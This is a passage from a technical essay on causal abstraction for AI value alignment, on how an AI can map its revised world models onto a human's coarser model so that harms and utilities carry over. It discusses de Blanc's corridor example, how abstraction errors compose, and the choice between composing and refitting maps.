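One remedy is to keep the mediating variables in the human's model. In the bottle example, adding variables for the two hits is enough, and the human can then check the verdict herself. The AI can use the set W that it holds fixed in its own model to work out which variables to add. Here W contains only the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit, which is also the natural thing to tell her.

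But adding variables doesn't always improve a verdict. Gössler and colleagues describe a lamp with three switches, each set to −1, 0 or 1. The lamp is on if at least two switches share a value. This is equivalent to at least one of the three values being missing, so a second model adds variables for whether each value is missing. Suppose the first switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1. Under Halpern's definition, the second and third switches are causes of the lamp being on in both models, but the first switch is a cause only in the second model. In that model, we can move the first switch to 0 while holding "the value 1 is missing" at false, and the lamp goes off, even though moving the switch would in reality make the value 1 go missing. Gössler and colleagues conclude that an analysis of causes shouldn't depend on which of several equivalent models is used.

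The other remedy is for the AI to judge causes and harms in its fine-grained model and give the human only the verdict. This takes a lot of computation. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern say that deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general, but they expect models in practice to have few variables. An AI's world model will have many, so the AI would need shortcuts such as the search procedures above.

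The bigger difficulty is that a very fine model can imply too many harms. Suppose the AI's model records whether the fat in diet 0 or the fat in diet 1 raised a patient's LDL, and a patient on diet 1 would have had LDL alone on either diet. If we hold fixed that the fat in diet 0 didn't raise her LDL and switch her to diet 0, her LDL is low. So diet 1 caused her illness and harmed her, just as Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break. By this reasoning, diet 1 harms all of the 5 per cent of people who are ill on it, including those who would have been ill on diet 0 too.

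This has the advantage that the figure no longer depends on constitutions that no trial can reveal. With the penalty of 3.5 per person, moving everyone to diet 1 would lose 0.175 and gain 0.15, so the AI would reject the move in both populations. But when nobody switches, 2 per cent of people would have been ill on either diet, and the human may not count them as victims of the move. Almost any two ways of reaching the same outcome differ in some physical detail, so in a fine enough model an outcome will rarely count as one that would have happened anyway.

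When the AI judges harm on someone's behalf, it should therefore let her decide which fine variables to hold fixed. She might accept "whose rock hit the bottle" but not "which values are missing" or "which fat raised the LDL". The AI can ask her about particular cases in terms she already understands: "These patients would have been ill on either diet. If we move them to diet 1 and its fat makes them ill, have we harmed them?"

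## Keeping values attached as the AI revises its model

An AI that learns will revise its world model, but the state map τ covers only the states of the old model. After a revision, people can *refit* by finding a new state map directly from the AI's new model to the human's, or *compose* by mapping the new model's states to the old model's and then applying τ. Composing requires nothing more from the human, so it is the obvious choice for an AI that revises its model often, provided that the composed map preserves the correspondence between the AI's model and the human's.

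### Four places become five

De Blanc studied an agent whose utility function U is defined on the states of its old model. In one of his examples, the agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers specified by how atoms move. The agent then adopts a quantum model that may contain no atoms. De Blanc looks for a function φ from new states to old ones and gives each new state v the score U(φ(v)). If φ is random, the score is the average of U(φ(v)).

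His models have finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent makes a move, and the probabilities of the model's next state depend on that move and the current state. The agent then observes something that depends on the next state. Both models have the same moves and observations.

To choose φ, de Blanc also looks for a function ψ from old states to new ones, so that each model can simulate the other. (He writes φ⁻¹, although ψ need not undo φ.) To predict a move with the old model, one translates the new state with φ, makes the move in the old model and translates the result back with ψ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far this is from the new model's own prediction:

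sum over outcomes of p · log(p/q),

where p is the new model's probability and q is the translated one. It is 0 if the two agree, and infinite if q rules out something that p allows. The criterion adds up the divergences for every state and move, in both directions, along with similar terms for the observations. The best φ and ψ are the pair with the smallest total.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. A search program, run ten times from random starting points, found this map as its best result:

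| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with almost equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

Composing the utility function with this map assigns 1 to the right end and 0 everywhere else, which is what de Blanc thought the agent should want.

### How the criterion differs from causal abstraction

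No state map for the corridor meets the standard of causal abstraction. In both models, the left end is the only place where moving left changes nothing, so the new left end has to map to the old one. Likewise, the new right end has to map to the old one. Three moves left from the right end lead to place 2 in the new model and place 1 in the old one, so new place 2 would have to map to old place 1. But one move right from the left end leads to place 2 in both models, so new place 2 would also have to map to old place 2.

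De Blanc's criterion instead accepts the best available map, which fits poorly in the middle. In the new model, an agent at place 3 that moves left is certain to reach place 2. The old model and his two maps give it a probability of 0.51 of reaching the left end and 0.35 of reaching place 2.

The agent's moves act as the allowed interventions, and the intervention map leaves them unchanged. The criterion includes every starting state in its total, so a total of 0 means the models agree wherever the agent starts, much as in a uniform transformation. Requiring the same observations also rules out some accidental matches, such as the earlier match between diets and a thermostat.

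However, the criterion penalises a model for leaving anything out. Suppose the agent keeps the four-place corridor but learns that it contains a lamp that the agent can't see and that stays on or off forever. The old model is an exact summary of the new one. But translating a state into the old model and back loses whether the lamp is on, which adds a penalty of 1 bit for each of the eight new states and each of the two moves, or 16 bits in total. Causal abstraction requires only that the coarse model be right about what it contains, which suits value transfer better, since people's concepts leave out most of what an AI knows.

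### Joining two correspondences

Write New, Old and Human for the three models. The maps from New to Old are τ₂, ω₂ and κ₂, and those from Old to Human are τ₁, ω₁ and κ₁. If both links are uniform transformations and the lists are countable, then for every context u and allowed intervention i,

τ₁(τ₂(New(u, i))) = τ₁(Old(κ₂(u), ω₂(i))) = Human(κ₁(κ₂(u)), ω₁(ω₂(i))).

So Human is a uniform transformation of New, as Beckers and Halpern state in their Theorem 3.9. The last step works only if ω₂(i) is on the list of interventions for which the link from Old to Human holds. Their definition guarantees this, because the list is part of the model and both links share it. If different people check the links at different times, they may well use different lists.

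Suppose the AI discovers that LDL comes in small and large particles, and that only the small kind causes disease, still only in people without HDL. (This is invented, like the rest of the example.) The human has already replaced total cholesterol with K (none, harmful or protected), so her model is a constructive abstraction of the AI's old one. The map τ₂ sets L to 1 if either kind of LDL is present. Everyone who has LDL on either diet and everyone who takes the harmful drug has the small kind.

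The old model is then a tau-abstraction of the new one if the list contains the diets and the two drugs, and the human's model is still right about all four. Suppose the AI now finds a drug that gives people only the large kind and removes their HDL. τ₂ maps this drug to (L,H)←(1,0), the same as the harmful drug, which in turn maps to "set K to harmful". The old model predicts disease and the new model predicts none, so this drug can't be on the list.

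The link between the human's model and the AI's can also limit the chain. If the human still used total cholesterol and that link's list contained only the diets, the chain would cover only the diets, even though the link between the AI's two models also covers drugs. The chain covers an intervention only if every link covers it, so adding a link can shorten the list of covered interventions but never lengthen it.

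### Which definitions allow it

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that exact transformations also compose, but both transformations must then use the same probabilities for the old model, as well as the same list of allowed interventions. Suppose the human's model is an exact transformation of the AI's old model for a population in which a tenth of people with T=1 have LDL. If the AI's new model reduces to its old one with half of them having LDL, the two transformations don't compose.

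Tau-abstractions compose because their induced intervention maps compose. If τ₂ maps the states compatible with an intervention onto exactly those compatible with its counterpart, and τ₁ does the same for that counterpart, then τ₁ ∘ τ₂ maps the states compatible with the original intervention onto exactly those compatible with the final counterpart.

Strong and constructive abstractions, as Beckers and Halpern define them, don't always compose. The model with K is a constructive abstraction of the model with L and H, and simplifying K to harmful and not harmful gives a constructive abstraction of the model with K. But as shown earlier, the two-valued model is not even a strong abstraction of the model with L and H, because of the intervention L←1. That intervention has no counterpart in the model with K, so the conditions for the two separate abstractions don't cover it. The two-valued model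 is still a tau-abstraction of the model with L and H for the interventions that have a counterpart at both steps.

| Definition | Do two links always join? | What they must share in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | yes | the old model, its list and its probabilities |
| Uniform transformation | yes | the old model and its list |
| Tau-abstraction | yes | the old model and its list |
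| Strong or constructive, as first defined | no | sharing the model is not enough |
| Constructive, setting whole clusters only | yes | the old model |

The last row holds because a cluster of clusters is itself a cluster. In recent work, Englberger and Dhami use category theory, the mathematics of how structures and the maps between them combine, to treat an abstraction as a *natural transformation*. This is roughly a set of translation maps, one for each coarse variable, such that running a mechanism and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then running the coarse mechanism. They point out that such abstractions compose, so causal models and the abstractions between them form a category.

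Lorenz and Tull use natural transformations between queries, and they prefer maps from coarse queries to fine ones, which avoid the problem with L←1. "Make K harmful" translates into a setting of both L and H, and then into a setting of both kinds of LDL and HDL, so no partial setting can enter the chain by accident. Each link must still cover every query that the previous link produces.

### How errors add up

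For approximate abstraction, suppose the link from New to Old has an error of at most e₂, and the link from Old to Human has an error of at most e₁, each in the worst case. As before, k is the largest factor by which τ₁ stretches a distance. The route from New to Human can go wrong at either link, and τ₁ stretches the first of these errors, so

total error ≤ e₁ + k·e₂.

If τ₁ doesn't enlarge distances, k is at most 1 and the errors at most add. Otherwise the total error can grow quickly. Ten links with an error of 0.01 each give a total error of at most 0.1 if no map stretches distances, but up to 10.23 if every map doubles them.

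Value transfer can avoid stretching. If people measure the distance between two states of any model by the difference in the scores that the chain of maps gives them, each map preserves distances exactly, so errors in utility add. Suppose the human's model starts out exact for the two diets and each revision adds an error of 0.01. The total stays below 0.075, the earlier limit for choosing the better diet, for seven revisions and passes it at the eighth. If people average the errors over interventions instead of taking the worst, neighboring links must also use the same mix of interventions on the model they share.

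Some measures of error don't behave this well. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, two successive simplifications can each have an arbitrarily small error while their combined error is arbitrarily large. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* gives an example with two air conditioners, each with 100 settings, that affect a room's temperature. The first simplification ignores the second air conditioner, and the next ignores the first as well. With both at their highest setting, the divergence is 0.22 for the first simplification, 0.39 for the next, and 1.52 for the two together. The original model gives a temperature above 1 in 39 per cent of cases, and the final model does so in about 1 per cent. (The paper prints 0.01 per cent, but its formulas give about 1 per cent.)

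This is a serious problem for composing de Blanc's maps, because he chooses them by the same divergence. Even if each revision in a chain looks harmless, the combined effect may not be.

The paper uses the *Jensen–Shannon distance* instead. If a fair coin flip determines which of two distributions an outcome is drawn from, the distance is the square root of the information, in bits, that the outcome gives about the flip. It lies between 0 and 1. The paper proves that the error of a combined transformation is never more than the sum of the errors of its steps. For the air conditioners, the two steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37, below their sum of 0.42.

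The same paper argues against measures that depend on a chosen distance between outcomes, because the modeller would have to decide how much each coarse variable matters before knowing whether that variable is useful. It adds that someone who knows the task can judge a model by how well it performs on that task. A person's utility function supplies that information, and without it a small measured error can still mean a large loss of expected utility. For example, a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.1 can mean that 12 per cent of the probability has moved. If the utilities of outcomes range from −4 to 1, that shift can change expected utility by up to 0.6, four times the difference between the two diets.

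### Composing or refitting

De Blanc's maps show how much composing can lose. Suppose the agent's goal is to stand at place 3 of the four-place corridor. It switches to the five-place model and then back, composing the maps each time. Place 3 is now worth 0.86 and place 2 is worth 0.13. After ten such round trips they are worth 0.48 and 0.43, so the agent hardly cares which one it stands on. Refitting to the original model would give 1 and 0 every time. (These figures follow from his published matrices. He doesn't discuss repeated revisions.)

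Refitting avoids this drift because each new map has only its own error. Felekis and colleagues note that any map learned from data is approximate, so the error is rarely 0, but it doesn't depend on how many revisions came before. De Blanc's practical proposal is closer to refitting. The programmer would specify the utility function on one model she understands, and software would translate it directly to every other model in a chosen family before anyone turns the agent on. This works only for models someone thought of in advance, and de Blanc says his method is intractable for large models.

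The main drawback of refitting is that it needs the human's model, which is mostly in her head. That model is also sparse, so many maps may fit it equally well. By contrast, two successive versions of an AI's model share a great deal of detail, which helps determine which state in one corresponds to which state in the other.

The drug that gives people only large-particle LDL shows what each method gets wrong. Composing says that K is harmful, and the human's model then predicts disease and values the drug at −4. Refitting looks for a map that makes her model correct, so it can't classify this state as harmful. But it could choose either "none" or "protected", since neither leads to disease:

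| Map from the new model to K | K after the new drug | Value in her model | Score by value transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composed | harmful | −4 | 1 |
| Refitted, option A | none | 0 | 0 |
| Refitted, option B | protected | 1 | 1 |

Under both refitted maps, her model is right about disease for every intervention that sets whole clusters. The maps differ on whether the drug gives her the cholesterol she values, and no test of the model's predictions can settle that. The composed map contains the answer because it records that LDL is present. So it makes sense to keep the composed map even when people refit, and to ask her about any state that the two maps score differently.

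Checking a map takes less work than finding one, so people could compose the maps after each revision and test the result directly against the human's model. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* found that about 30 sampled interventions were generally enough for a stable score, though a simulated gas needed more. When an invalid model left out a hidden common cause, measures gave an error near 0 if they never intervened on the omitted variables and near 1 if they did. A revision often adds variables that τ ignores, and the test would miss their effects unless it also intervened on them.

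If a revision changes only part of the AI's model, people could use the embeddings of Schooltink and Zennaro to refit the corresponding part of the map and leave the rest unchanged.

The human's model may change as well. If she replaced total cholesterol with K after the AI explained the two drugs, refitting to her first model would bring back the old mistake. The reference should be the latest model she has accepted, along with a record of why she changed it.

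### When a revision overturns the old model

All the results on composition assume that the old model is at least roughly a summary of the new one. This assumption can fail even for a very simple model. In the corridor example, the agent was wrong about the corridor's length, and no state map can repair that.

One response is to keep the old model and treat its mistakes as chance, as in the projected abstractions of Xia and Bareinboim. If some people on the diets turn out to have only the large kind of LDL, the old model can assign LDL without HDL a probability of causing disease equal to the share of people in that state who have the small kind. This keeps the chain intact for the diets. But the human's model would wrongly predict the effect of any drug that gives only one of the two kinds, as it did with total cholesterol.

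Refitting doesn't use the old model, so her model can fit the AI's new model exactly even though the model in between was wrong, as it does under both refitted maps. This is particularly useful when an AI adopts a bad theory for a while. Suppose it dropped HDL from its model and later found evidence that brought HDL back. A chain through the model without HDL loses the distinction between harmful and protected cholesterol, and no later link can restore it, but a refitted map can.

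A large gap between the human's model and the AI's new model doesn't show which is wrong. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* notes that a simplified model may be closer to reality than the model it came from. It proposes measuring a model's error against reality with a game. One player chooses an intervention and flips a coin to decide whether to carry it out or simulate it in the model, and the other sees the outcome and guesses which happened. If people have measured the new model's error this way, they know that the error of the human's model is at most that amount plus the error between the two models. They should test the new model before accepting a revision that overturns something the human cares about, because the new model may be wrong.

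If the new model holds up and refitting fails too, some of her concepts may refer to nothing in it, as with the contented ancestors in the earlier example. De Blanc suggests treating the old and new models as one model in which only some states have utilities, and having the agent generalise those utilities to the rest. He doesn't say how, and many ways of generalising would agree on the states she has judged. Until she has judged some of the new states, the AI has no basis for choosing one way of generalising over another.
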